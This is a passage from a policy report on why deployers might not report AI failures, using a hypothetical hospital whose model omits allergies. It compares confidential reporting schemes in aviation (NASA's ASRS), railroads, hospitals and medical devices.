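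The hospital is in a somewhat better position, because a report to the developer may bring it a repaired model. But it can get the same repair if somebody else reports the fault. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that another hospital will report it. Its own report then makes a difference in only the other 40% of cases, and r falls from 0.05 to 0.02. If every hospital reasons this way, the developer may never hear about the fault. An investigator would suspect free riding if several deployers, when told of a fault, said they had seen it months ago and assumed the developer knew.

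Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more optimistic conclusion with a model in which sharing makes customers more confident in a firm's products and so can increase sales. When one firm shares more, the other has reason to do the same. They find that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries. A confidential scheme would lose much of this advantage because customers would not know that the hospital had reported anything. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about how firms behave, so neither can show how common free riding is. Gordon and colleagues mention that the little evidence available at the time suggested that members of US industry centres for security information shared little.

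One response to free riding is to give information only to those who contribute it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* for safety information exchanged between developers. This restriction would be harder to apply to fixes for an open-weight model, because once a developer publishes corrected weights, hospitals that never reported a failure can download them too.

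### Causes that immunity cannot cure

Often nobody has noticed the failure or recognised it as one, which was the main problem in the American hospital studies. The rule does not apply in these cases, because nobody is making a decision. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. A slow pattern of missing allergies could also go unnoticed until the logs are deleted, and might then never be found.

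An auditor who finds an unreported failure cannot tell from that alone whether the hospital missed it or hid it, but workarounds are a useful clue. If nurses have started to type allergies into every summary by hand, somebody has noticed the fault, even if the incident system has no record of it.

People who do notice a failure may not know whom to tell. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and security flaws and found that only three relied on direct submissions. A hospital that downloaded its model from a public site may have no contract with the developer and know no one there. It may also be unsure whether to report to the developer at all, since its own fine-tuning could have caused the fault. Reports that turn up in odd places, such as a public forum or the inbox of the company that sold the hospital its servers, are the sign of this problem.

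Reporting also takes time. A nurse might need ten minutes to report an allergy missing from a patient's record, but an engineer could need days to assemble the records of an agent that used several tools and passed work to other agents. Kolt and colleagues say that even large AI companies may lack the resources to collect and document the information a reporting scheme requires. If time is the obstacle, an investigator should find half-finished forms, and fewer reports from busy shifts than from quiet ones where each patient needs a similar amount of work.

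Finally, people may have reported before, heard nothing back, and concluded that r is close to zero. They may be right. The clearest sign of this discouragement would be that people who have reported once are less likely to report the next failure than colleagues who have never reported. There is little direct evidence on how much time pressure and lack of feedback discourage AI deployers from reporting, so a new scheme would benefit from asking them about both.

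The table below applies each cause to the hospital's original sum, changing one value at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Cause | What changes | Reporting pays only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original values) | | 4.5% |
| Embarrassment | D rises to $3 million, because patients would go elsewhere | 3% |
| Liability | p itself rises from 2% to 10% | 4.5%, so the hospital stops reporting |
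| Competitive secrecy | c rises to $60,000, because staff must remove sensitive details | 2% |
| Waiting for others | r falls to 0.02 | 1.5% |
| Nobody knows whom to tell | c rises to $30,000, because staff must find the right recipient | 3.5% |
| Reporting takes time | c rises to $50,000 | 2.5% |
| Nothing came of the last report | r falls to 0.005 | Reporting never pays |

Immunity works by lowering p or D. In the last row, the report is worth $10,000 to the hospital and costs $10,000 to prepare, so the hospital would gain nothing by reporting even if p were zero. Immunity therefore could not change its decision. A developer could change it by acting on reports and telling the hospital what it had repaired.

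### Whether customers complain anyway

One could reasonably object that the hospital depends on accurate discharge summaries, so it will complain about errors, as customers do with any faulty product. People did report more than a third of the incidents in Microsoft's AI services.

The objection is strongest when the fault recurs and only the developer can fix it. If the model omits an allergy every week, a repair might lower the chance of a serious repeat by 50 percentage points. The report would then be worth $1 million to the hospital, which would gain by reporting as long as p was below 49.5%. A support contract also makes reporting more attractive, because it gives the hospital someone to call and the developer a reason to respond. It may also oblige the developer to keep the complaint confidential.

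Customers also have little reason to stay quiet when a report could do them little harm. If a report could cost the hospital at most $100,000, the hospital would gain by reporting at any p below 90%. Many everyday complaints, such as summaries that are too long or use the wrong date format, probably carry this little risk.

Suppose that repeating a more serious failure would cost $20 million instead of $2 million, and that the damage from a report would rise by the same factor. The threshold for p would rise only from 4.5% to 4.95%, but p itself would probably be much higher, because someone who has suffered serious harm is more likely to sue and demand the hospital's documents. The hospital would have far more reason to want a repair, but might be less willing to ask for one. A developer that relied on complaints could therefore hear much about minor faults and little about dangerous ones.

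A deployer that runs the model itself can also often solve its own problem by rewriting the prompt, returning to an earlier version or switching to another developer's model. This improves the hospital's summaries, but the fault stays in the weights that other hospitals use.

Even a customer that complains may leave out what the developer needs. One insurer in the study by Schwarcz and colleagues discussed cyberattacks with clients after paying their claims, so that they no longer had to fear that an honest answer would cost them the money. According to an underwriter, clients and their lawyers often still revealed little, even though this sometimes led the insurer not to renew the policy. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that removing a single penalty may not be enough to make people talk.

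A developer could test the objection by asking several self-hosting customers what share of the minor failures and what share of the serious failures in their internal records they had reported to it. If they had reported 60% of the minor failures and 10% of the serious ones, the developer would know that it could not rely on complaints to learn about serious failures.

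## How aviation's confidential reporting system works

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its other pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

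The United crew had noticed the danger and reported it to their airline, but nobody had a way to share the details with other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the ASRS newsletter, traces the system's origin to this gap.

### Why pilots report to NASA and not to the FAA

The FAA had already tried to collect reports of near misses between aircraft, through a scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971 and gave reporters some immunity. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history, the immunity ended after about a year, and reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme. Many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had helped to collect.

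Five months after the TWA crash, the FAA tried again with its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), which let anyone report a safety problem to the agency. If one person involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved, except for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA promised to protect reporters' names only if they asked in writing, and only as far as the law allowed.

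Most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they did not trust the FAA with the reports. The FAA later acknowledged that its enforcement role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program" (quoted in Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*).

NASA studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), all reports went to NASA from 15 April 1976. NASA runs the system, while the FAA pays for it and grants the immunity. Before pilots' and controllers' organisations would recommend the system to their members, they got NASA to agree to keep airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of its database.

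NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, according to its first quarterly review, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun, citing testimony to Congress, says reporting increased about tenfold under NASA.

The FAA had waived penalties on nearly the same terms in 1975, so immunity alone cannot explain the increase. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of it, but NASA also offered firmer confidentiality, and the organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme now urged their members to take part. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects. But the earlier near-miss scheme seems to have attracted reports for as long as immunity lasted, even though the FAA ran it. A regulator may therefore be able to collect reports as long as it keeps its promises to the people who send them.

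### The fight over immunity in 1979

In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He argued that it let offenders escape punishment. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also claimed that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

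Pilots, controllers and the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA objected. The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had missed the deadline, then 45 days, for asking NASA whether anyone had filed a report. ASRS managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

Some objections rested on a misunderstanding. Bond's plan would still have prevented the FAA from seeing the reports, but the head of the largest pilots' union warned that nobody would give details of an incident and then let the FAA "build a case" from them. The designers of a reporting scheme therefore have to consider what reporters believe about their protection as well as what the rules provide.

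The two sides compromised. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) kept a narrower waiver, and the FAA amended its regulations to ban using the reports in enforcement.

| | 1975 | 1976 | Since July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA | NASA | NASA |
| Whom the waiver covers | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only people who report |
| Deadline | 5 days | 5 days, or 15 if NASA had notice within 5 | 10 days |
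| What the FAA gives up | Disciplinary action | Disciplinary action | Fines and suspensions, but not a finding of violation |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | None | Can rule out the waiver |

### What the waiver covers today

The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not fine a person or suspend their certificate (their licence to fly or do other aviation work) if they meet four conditions:

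1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the incident.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

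The FAA can still investigate and formally find that the person broke a rule. The waiver removes only the sanction.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude on 1 March. A controller sees this on radar and informs the FAA. The pilot reports the mistake to NASA on 8 March and keeps the receipt. The FAA can still use the radar record and the controller's account to find a violation, but it will not fine or suspend the pilot. If the pilot makes the same mistake two years later, the FAA will not waive the penalty again because of the earlier finding. It would not have waived the first penalty either if the pilot had reported on 15 March instead of 8 March.

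A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are information about accidents and information about crimes. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) quotes the regulation in full.

This ban protects some pilots who do not qualify for the waiver. The pilot who reported on 15 March could face a fine, but the FAA would have to prove its case without the report. The same is true of a pilot who broke a rule on purpose, unless the violation was a crime. The ban is also part of a regulation, while the waiver is a policy described in a circular that does not have the force of law, by its own terms.

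The waiver for pilots does not apply to air traffic controllers, who have the Air Traffic Safety Action Program instead. Only individuals report to ASRS, so it is not a model for giving immunity to a company or a hospital.

### What a pilot gains by reporting

The hospital in the earlier example reports only if r × L, the value it expects from a repair, exceeds the cost and risk of reporting. A pilot has another reason to report, because the waiver is valuable even if nobody repairs anything. For a pilot, reporting pays if

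r × L + q × S > c + p × D

Here q is the chance that the FAA learns of the violation from another source and would penalise it, and S is the penalty's cost to the pilot. If q is 5% and a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay, the waiver is worth $1,000. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing for a routine government review, estimates that a report takes half an hour and values a skilled reporter's time at $60 an hour, so c is $30. Even if r is zero, the pilot gains by reporting as long as p × D is less than $970. Confidentiality and the ban on using reports for enforcement keep p low.

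AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, legal guidance from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the waiver as a common reason for filing. The airline that handed out blank forms in the 1970s was encouraging its pilots to file for the same reason. Bond saw this as abuse, but it also brought in reports that NASA might not otherwise have received.

ASRS attracts reports partly because the FAA has many rules, penalises people who break them and often has another way to find out about violations. A waiver of penalties gives the nurse's hospital no reason to report a missing allergy if no authority would have fined it for the near miss, because S is then zero.

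### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot finds that two charts show different turn directions for the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting to continue. The pilot fills in a form on NASA's website. The top part, called the identification strip, is for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers. The rest has questions about the flight and space to describe what happened. Reporters are asked to give the type of aircraft, such as a Boeing 737, but not the registration or flight number.

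The organisations that backed ASRS in 1976 wanted NASA to leave aircraft make and model out of its database. NASA has more recently searched its records for particular faults on Boeing 737s at the FAA's request, so it evidently now includes them. In a similar system for AI, a developer would need to know which version of its model failed, but could often do without the name of the hospital using it.

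According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to December 2023, staff then record when the report arrived, and two analysts read it within five working days. (Hooey, who directed ASRS, gave a figure of three days in 2021.) The analysts, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, sort the report by subject, decide how closely to examine it and check whether it describes an urgent hazard.

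NASA also screens reports for accidents and crimes, which ASRS does not cover. It sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. The reporter's name stays on both kinds of report. ASRS is therefore mainly a system for near misses and hazards. An AI scheme with the same limits would protect the nurse who caught the missing allergy but might pass on the name of a nurse who reported that a patient had died.

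If other people have reported the same event, the analysts combine the reports into one record. They may call the pilot to ask, for example, which editions of the charts disagreed. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports required a call in 1979, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.

When analysts examine a report in detail, they code its facts into standard categories so that others can search for them. They remove names, companies and anything else that could identify the reporter, and make the date and time less precise. They do this by hand because a detail that is harmless in one report may identify someone in another. NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, and the pilot can use its date stamp to claim the waiver. After a final check, the record enters the database and NASA destroys the original report.

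A report to ASRS starts out confidential and becomes anonymous. This protects the pilot well, since NASA cannot reveal a name it no longer has. The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that nobody's confidentiality had been breached under NASA's management. But NASA also cannot ask the pilot a new question if a pattern emerges a year later. This could be a serious limitation for AI, because a developer may need several exchanges with the hospital before it can reproduce a failure.

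Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, a guide to its data. AOPA put the share at about 7% in 2018. NASA keeps only a broad category for the rest. The contract to run ASRS costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each report NASA expected in 2025. Examining every report in full would cost much more.

### Alerts, the database and the newsletter

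If analysts think a hazard should be corrected, they alert an organisation that can correct it. They send alert bulletins for urgent problems and "For Your Information" notices for others. NASA discusses some of these problems with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 1979, analysts issued a bulletin only if the report was credible, the hazard was not due to somebody's negligence, and a technically feasible solution existed.

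In 2023, NASA sent an alert about charts that had conflicting information about a holding pattern. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October. After another alert that year, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

Alerts are rare compared with reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports. By April 2026, it had issued more than 8,150 alerts in total.

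The public can search the de-identified records online, and people have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. NASA's staff also run searches on request. Of about 230 requests from 2014 to 2023, 58 came from the FAA and only one from an aircraft manufacturer. Manufacturers can search the database themselves, so this does not prove that they ignore it. But an AI developer might not read reports about its models unless somebody sent them.

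NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, in which pilots and others describe their mistakes in their own words. It typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. A pilot can learn from a colleague's account of a misheard clearance without waiting for the FAA to change a procedure. Hospitals could use a similar newsletter about AI failures to learn what to check for, even if the developer never fixed the model.

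### How many reports come through airlines

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month. According to the April 2026 newsletter, it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received fewer in February. The newsletter gives the total since 1976 as more than 2.3 million.

Much of this growth comes from programmes in which employees report to their own airline. USAir, American Airlines and Alaska Airlines had early versions. The FAA (1996) proposed standard rules for these programmes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. Airlines can forward employees' reports to NASA electronically, so employees don't have to write the same report twice.

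NASA expected ASRS to receive up to 126,000 reports in 2025. Airlines would forward about 107,100 of them (85%), and people would send the other 18,900 directly to NASA.

NASA credits the steady flow of reports to people being able to report to it instead of to an employer or a regulator. That explanation fully applies only to the direct reports. Most of the others come from people who were willing to use their airline's system, so they are weaker evidence that a neutral recipient makes people more willing to report. Still, NASA receives 18,900 direct reports a year, or about 1,575 a month, which is almost four times the early rate.

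Reports increased greatly after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, but this growth also doesn't show whether Bond's critics were right about immunity, because reports forwarded by airlines could hide a drop in some kinds of report. Eisenbraun predicted that the new terms would change what people reported. Since only people who filed a report could now claim the waiver, several people might report the same event, while someone with a previous violation would have less reason to report at all.

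### Whether ASRS makes flying safer

Like other counts of voluntary reports, ASRS totals cannot show how often something goes wrong, and some people have much stronger reasons to report than others. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260. Pilots do not necessarily make 18 times as many mistakes, because they may be more numerous, more afraid of losing their certificates, or better served by their airlines' reporting systems.

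The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and then recovered.

Charles Billings, who designed ASRS with colleagues at NASA, thought its value lay in studying the narratives carefully rather than counting events. A single clear account can establish that a hazard exists.

The best evidence that ASRS prevents accidents comes from fixes that can be traced to a report. In the late 1970s, a pilot flying over mountains near Las Vegas at night received permission to descend to 3,500 feet. Worried, the pilot asked several times for the minimum safe altitude and eventually learned that it was 4,800 feet. NASA, which had already received a similar report, told the FAA, and the FAA changed the procedures at Las Vegas before an accident occurred. A similar hazard had led to the crash of TWA 514.

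Such cases do not show how often reports lead to repairs. In the first three months, NASA sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108 of them, but a response may only be an acknowledgement. NASA's published examples also tend to involve cheap repairs, such as correcting a chart or repainting a sign. Getting a repair made is harder when it would cost an airline money or force an airport to handle fewer flights.

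NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including a 1981 rule that limits cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight and the training that teaches crews to work together and question one another. These changes may well have saved many more lives than the individual repairs. But many people and organisations worked on them, so it is hard to know what would have happened without ASRS.

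In 1979, an advisory committee asked the FAA and the aviation industry whether ASRS had made flying safer. The FAA's answers were largely negative, while the industry identified significant benefits. Both had a stake in the dispute over immunity then under way. The committee praised ASRS but acknowledged that it had not yet significantly changed the organisations that run aviation. In 2025, NASA received 640 public comments on ASRS, which it described as overwhelmingly supportive, but people who value a programme are more likely to write in its defence.

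A fall in accidents since 1976 would not prove that ASRS prevented them, because aircraft, air traffic control and ground equipment have all improved greatly, as Reynard notes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Reynard directed ASRS and so had no reason to play down its contribution. NASA concedes in its anniversary newsletter that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

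There is good evidence that ASRS persuades people to describe mistakes they would otherwise hide, and that some of their reports lead to repairs. The evidence that it has reduced the accident rate is much weaker. NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself, so any effect on safety depends on what the FAA, airports, airlines and manufacturers do with the information.

### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

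On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed close to the approach path for one runway.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the causes included the FAA's decision to put the route there and its failure to regularly review the available data or act on recommendations. Other causes were that the helicopter's crew did not keep clear of the jet and that one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners.

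In 1974, TWA's pilots had no access to United's warning. Before the 2025 collision, the FAA had several warnings and did not act on them. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* mentions safety data that showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chairwoman, describes others:

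- In 2023, the facility that directs aircraft towards the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request never reached higher levels because it was "too political".
- A retired FAA specialist who audited the control tower as a contractor told its manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes.
- Auditors found cases in which helicopters flew close to arriving airliners and controllers told neither crew about the other.
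- In November 2024, auditors heard a controller assure arriving crews that nearby helicopters could see them, before the helicopter pilots had confirmed it.

These warnings came from the FAA's own staff, auditors and data, so they do not show how well NASA handles reports. But they help explain how an organisation can receive warnings and still leave a hazard in place.

One reason is that people can mistake a sign of a larger problem for a minor lapse. Investigators concluded that controllers were skipping standard phrases because the tower had more traffic than it could comfortably handle and they had become used to taking shortcuts to "make it work". Without that explanation, the controllers could seem to need only a reminder. The FAA had the audit results but did not recognise them as evidence of a problem with the whole operation. A developer could make a similar mistake if it treated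 each missing allergy as the result of a badly written prompt and never asked whether the model generally tended to omit details.

Another likely reason is the disruption and expense involved. The FAA could correct a chart without upsetting anyone, but a lower arrival rate would have meant fewer flights or more delays. A system for spacing out arrivals had been available at the same facility for at least ten years, and controllers had trained on it, but nobody had switched it on. As of February 2025, the project was on hold because of budget constraints. The FAA could have taken both steps earlier, but took them only after the collision. It temporarily reduced the arrival rate, and the facility began limited use of the spacing system that October.

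People who raised concerns also received little response. The FAA turned down the request for a lower arrival rate without telling the facility why, which violated its own review process. People at the facility may have had less reason to report again, like a hospital whose last report led to nothing.

More warnings might not have helped. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the automatic conflict alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts that require no action. In the half hour before the collision, a conflict alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. These alerts concern aircraft already in the air, not hazards that somebody has time to study, but frequent false alarms could also dull the attention of people who read incident reports. NASA issues only one alert for every few hundred reports, which makes each alert harder to overlook.

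The NTSB recommended that the Army find out what discourages its helicopter pilots from using safety reporting systems. It also recommended that the FAA promptly notify the people involved in a near miss, while the data they would need to study it still exists.

The NTSB also recommended that the FAA agree on an objective definition of a close encounter and publish every case with its location, which would make it harder for the FAA to overlook a pattern. With such a list, an airline or a journalist could have counted the encounters along the Potomac and asked the FAA why the helicopter route was still open.

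## What happened when other industries adopted confidential reporting

ASRS benefits because pilots fear a penalty and the regulator that imposes it can also waive it. Four other schemes lacked one or both of these advantages, and their results differ widely.

| | Who reports | To whom | What protects the reporter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Workers, if their railroad has joined | NASA | A promise of no discipline and no government penalty | Useful repairs, but the largest freight railroads have not fully joined |
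| US hospitals | Hospitals and their staff | Patient safety organisations | Privilege | Wide participation, with disputes about what the privilege covers |
| US medical devices | Hospitals, by law | The manufacturer, and the FDA for deaths | Limits on using the report in lawsuits | Hospitals have often failed to report |
| Nuclear power | Companies that run plants | Industry bodies | Secrecy from the public | Every US operator takes part |

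### Why most railroads stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railroads, began a trial of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007 and made it a full programme in 2014. Workers report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details from the reports, as it does for ASRS. The scheme excludes injuries, serious accidents and wilful violations. NASA sends each accepted report to a review team at the railroad, where managers, union representatives and usually an FRA inspector look for the cause and recommend a fix.

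GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined the confidential close call reporting system. They included Amtrak and several big commuter railroads, so participants employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 eligible workers, or 23%. None of the seven largest freight railroads, known as Class I, took part.

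NASA expected at most about 4,000 rail reports in 2025, a small fraction of the number from aviation. Processing them costs about as much in total as processing the aviation reports, so each rail report costs about $750, compared with $24 for each report to ASRS, the aviation system.

A pilot can send a report to NASA without the airline's approval, but railroad workers can use C3RS only if their employer has signed an agreement with the FRA and any unions involved. A railroad can therefore keep its whole workforce out of the scheme by not signing. The employer has to sign because it can suspend or dismiss workers itself, and the FRA cannot promise on its behalf that it won't. In return, the railroad generally gets the same protection from FRA penalties as the worker who reported.

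GAO asked 14 railroads outside the scheme, including all seven Class I companies, why they had not joined. It picked the railroads by hand, so the numbers do not represent the industry, and some gave several reasons:

- Ten, including all the Class I railroads, already had their own reporting systems.
- Six objected to the limits on discipline. Half of these feared that workers would report just to escape punishment.
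- Five thought reports would arrive too slowly. NASA holds each one for at least 30 days to make it harder to guess who sent it, though it warns railroads about urgent hazards within about five days.
- Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. One small railroad had so few workers and incidents that managers could guess who had reported. Another worried that the FRA inspector on the review team would remember what the team had discussed during the next inspection.

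A company's own hotline is not a full substitute. Unions say workers avoid these hotlines because they fear retribution, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). The information a hotline collects also stays inside one company.

The railroads' trade association wanted to be able to discipline repeat offenders. It told Fortune that aviation allows discipline when someone reports the same violation twice in five years. But under the FAA's rule, a pilot loses the waiver if the FAA has previously found that they committed a violation, not if they have previously filed a report. Under the association's version, a worker who had reported once would have a reason to hide the next mistake.

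Two Class I railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, took part in the trial and then left. One former participant told GAO that the number of close calls did not seem to be falling. If the railroad was counting reports, that is weak evidence of failure, because a successful scheme can increase the number of reports. Two small railroads withdrew in 2022 after their management changed.

In February 2023, a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. A month later, Vantuono's *AAR* reported the trade association's promise that all seven Class I railroads would join the confidential reporting scheme. Norfolk Southern started a limited trial, and BNSF Railway agreed to a one-year trial for about 650 dispatchers. The other companies wanted changes first. A working group of railroads, unions and officials discussed these changes for two years but reached an impasse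 in March 2025, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. As of August 2025, no Class I railroad had fully joined. The railroads added more recently to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* are mostly small lines, along with Metrolink, a commuter railroad in southern California.

### What happened at the railroads that joined

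Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) evaluated four trial sites in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*. They found fewer derailments at three sites, fewer disciplinary hearings at two and a better safety culture at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%.

The evidence for the whole programme is weaker. CBS News cites an FRA analysis in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads and 3% at others. But *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), which used the FRA's accident data, found lower accident rates at participating railroads only in some cases and not consistently over time. It also could not rule out other causes. Many participants carry passengers while most other railroads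 carry freight, and a company willing to give up some of its power to punish may already be safer.

Many reports contained too little to work with. One review team received a report that consisted only of the words "I was speeding." In the year to March 2022, NASA needed to call back about 73% of reporters and succeeded in 60% of those cases, which left about 29% of reports without the detail analysts wanted. Some workers did not answer because the call came from an unknown number.

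The fixes were mostly inexpensive. Multer and colleagues classified 232 of them, of which 43.5% were administrative or organisational changes and 15.5% were engineering changes. Written communication was the most common single type. Two railroads told GAO that they had dealt with the easy problems early on, and one of them said its managers hesitated to pay to fix the rest. Only one railroad in the 2024 evaluation, Metro-North in New York, formally tracked its fixes and their effects. It had appointed a manager to run the programme full time.

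A correction made at one site may not reach others with the same problem. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one railroad. A review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider correction. Similarly, a hospital that corrects only its own AI prompt leaves the problem uncorrected at any other hospital that has it.

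Workers in that trial also had little trust in the promise of protection. The railroad had planned a 12-month trial, and it had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. A worker who reported a mistake could reasonably wonder whether the protection would outlast the trial.

### Hospitals and the limits of privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses the fear that a candid report will end up in court. It lets hospitals send safety information to patient safety organisations, independent bodies that analyse reports from many hospitals. Material a hospital prepares for this purpose is generally privileged. The Act also forbids hospitals from retaliating against employees who report in good faith. The privilege does not cover medical records, so a patient who sues can still find out what happened.

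Legal protection seems to matter to doctors. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. The survey did not measure whether doctors actually reported more when they had that protection.

A 2019 HHS OIG study found that more than half of the general hospitals that treat Medicare patients worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent harm. That figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion and doesn't measure how much harm they prevented. Some hospitals outside the scheme thought it duplicated their other safety work, much as the big railroads did.

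Learning from reports across the country took longer. The Act provided for a national network of databases to combine the reports, but the network did not publish its first data until 2019. Hospitals and patient safety organisations had recorded events in different formats, which made the reports hard to combine.

Courts have disagreed about what the privilege covers. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. Kentucky's Supreme Court limited the privilege in 2014, then softened its position in 2016. In 2018, an Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege for reports that a hospital had prepared for its patient safety organisation. Whether a hospital's lawyer approves a candid report might therefore depend on the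 state.

Privilege also does not help staff notice events they would otherwise miss. The hospitals in HHS OIG's later record review missed half of the harm events, although patient safety organisations had existed for about a decade by then.

### Medical devices and the duty to tell the manufacturer

A hospital that uses a medical device is in much the same position as a deployer of AI, because it sees the failures and the manufacturer can correct the product. A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 803.30, requires hospitals to tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who the manufacturer is.

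Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injure nobody. A similar rule for AI would therefore require a report if a patient had a severe allergic reaction, but not if the nurse caught the omission.

The law gives hospitals some protection. Lawyers generally cannot use these reports in private lawsuits unless the reporter knew the information was false. The FDA may not name the hospital publicly except in an enforcement action, although it may tell the manufacturer which hospital reported.

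Many hospitals still did not comply. Starting in December 2015, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after problems with two kinds of device became public. In October 2016, it announced that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries, and some lacked adequate reporting procedures. Staff often did not know the rules. The FDA had chosen hospitals where it suspected problems, so the results cannot be used to estimate a national rate of noncompliance, but the agency did not think these hospitals were unusual.

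One of the devices was the duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat. Bacteria on the tube could survive cleaning and infect the next patient. In 2016, Democratic staff on the Senate health committee reported that hospitals with outbreaks did not appear to have sent manufacturers the required forms. The manufacturers therefore lacked reports that could have linked outbreaks at different hospitals.

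However, the largest manufacturer, Olympus, already knew about some infections in Europe. In 2018, its Japanese subsidiary pleaded guilty in the US to failing to file required reports about them and agreed to pay $85 million. Better reporting by hospitals would not have been enough if the manufacturer withheld what it knew.

The other device, the power morcellator, cuts up tissue during surgery and can spread an undetected cancer. The FDA allowed the first one onto the market in 1991 but received no report of such a spread until December 2013. When a cancer appears months after surgery, a surgeon might not link it to the device. AI failures with delayed effects, such as a model giving slightly wrong doses, could be just as hard to trace.

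The wording of a duty to report also matters. Wei and Heim describe a study of US state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. A company could similarly avoid a duty to report AI "model failures" by classifying every failure as a user's mistake.

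### Nuclear power, peer pressure and insurance

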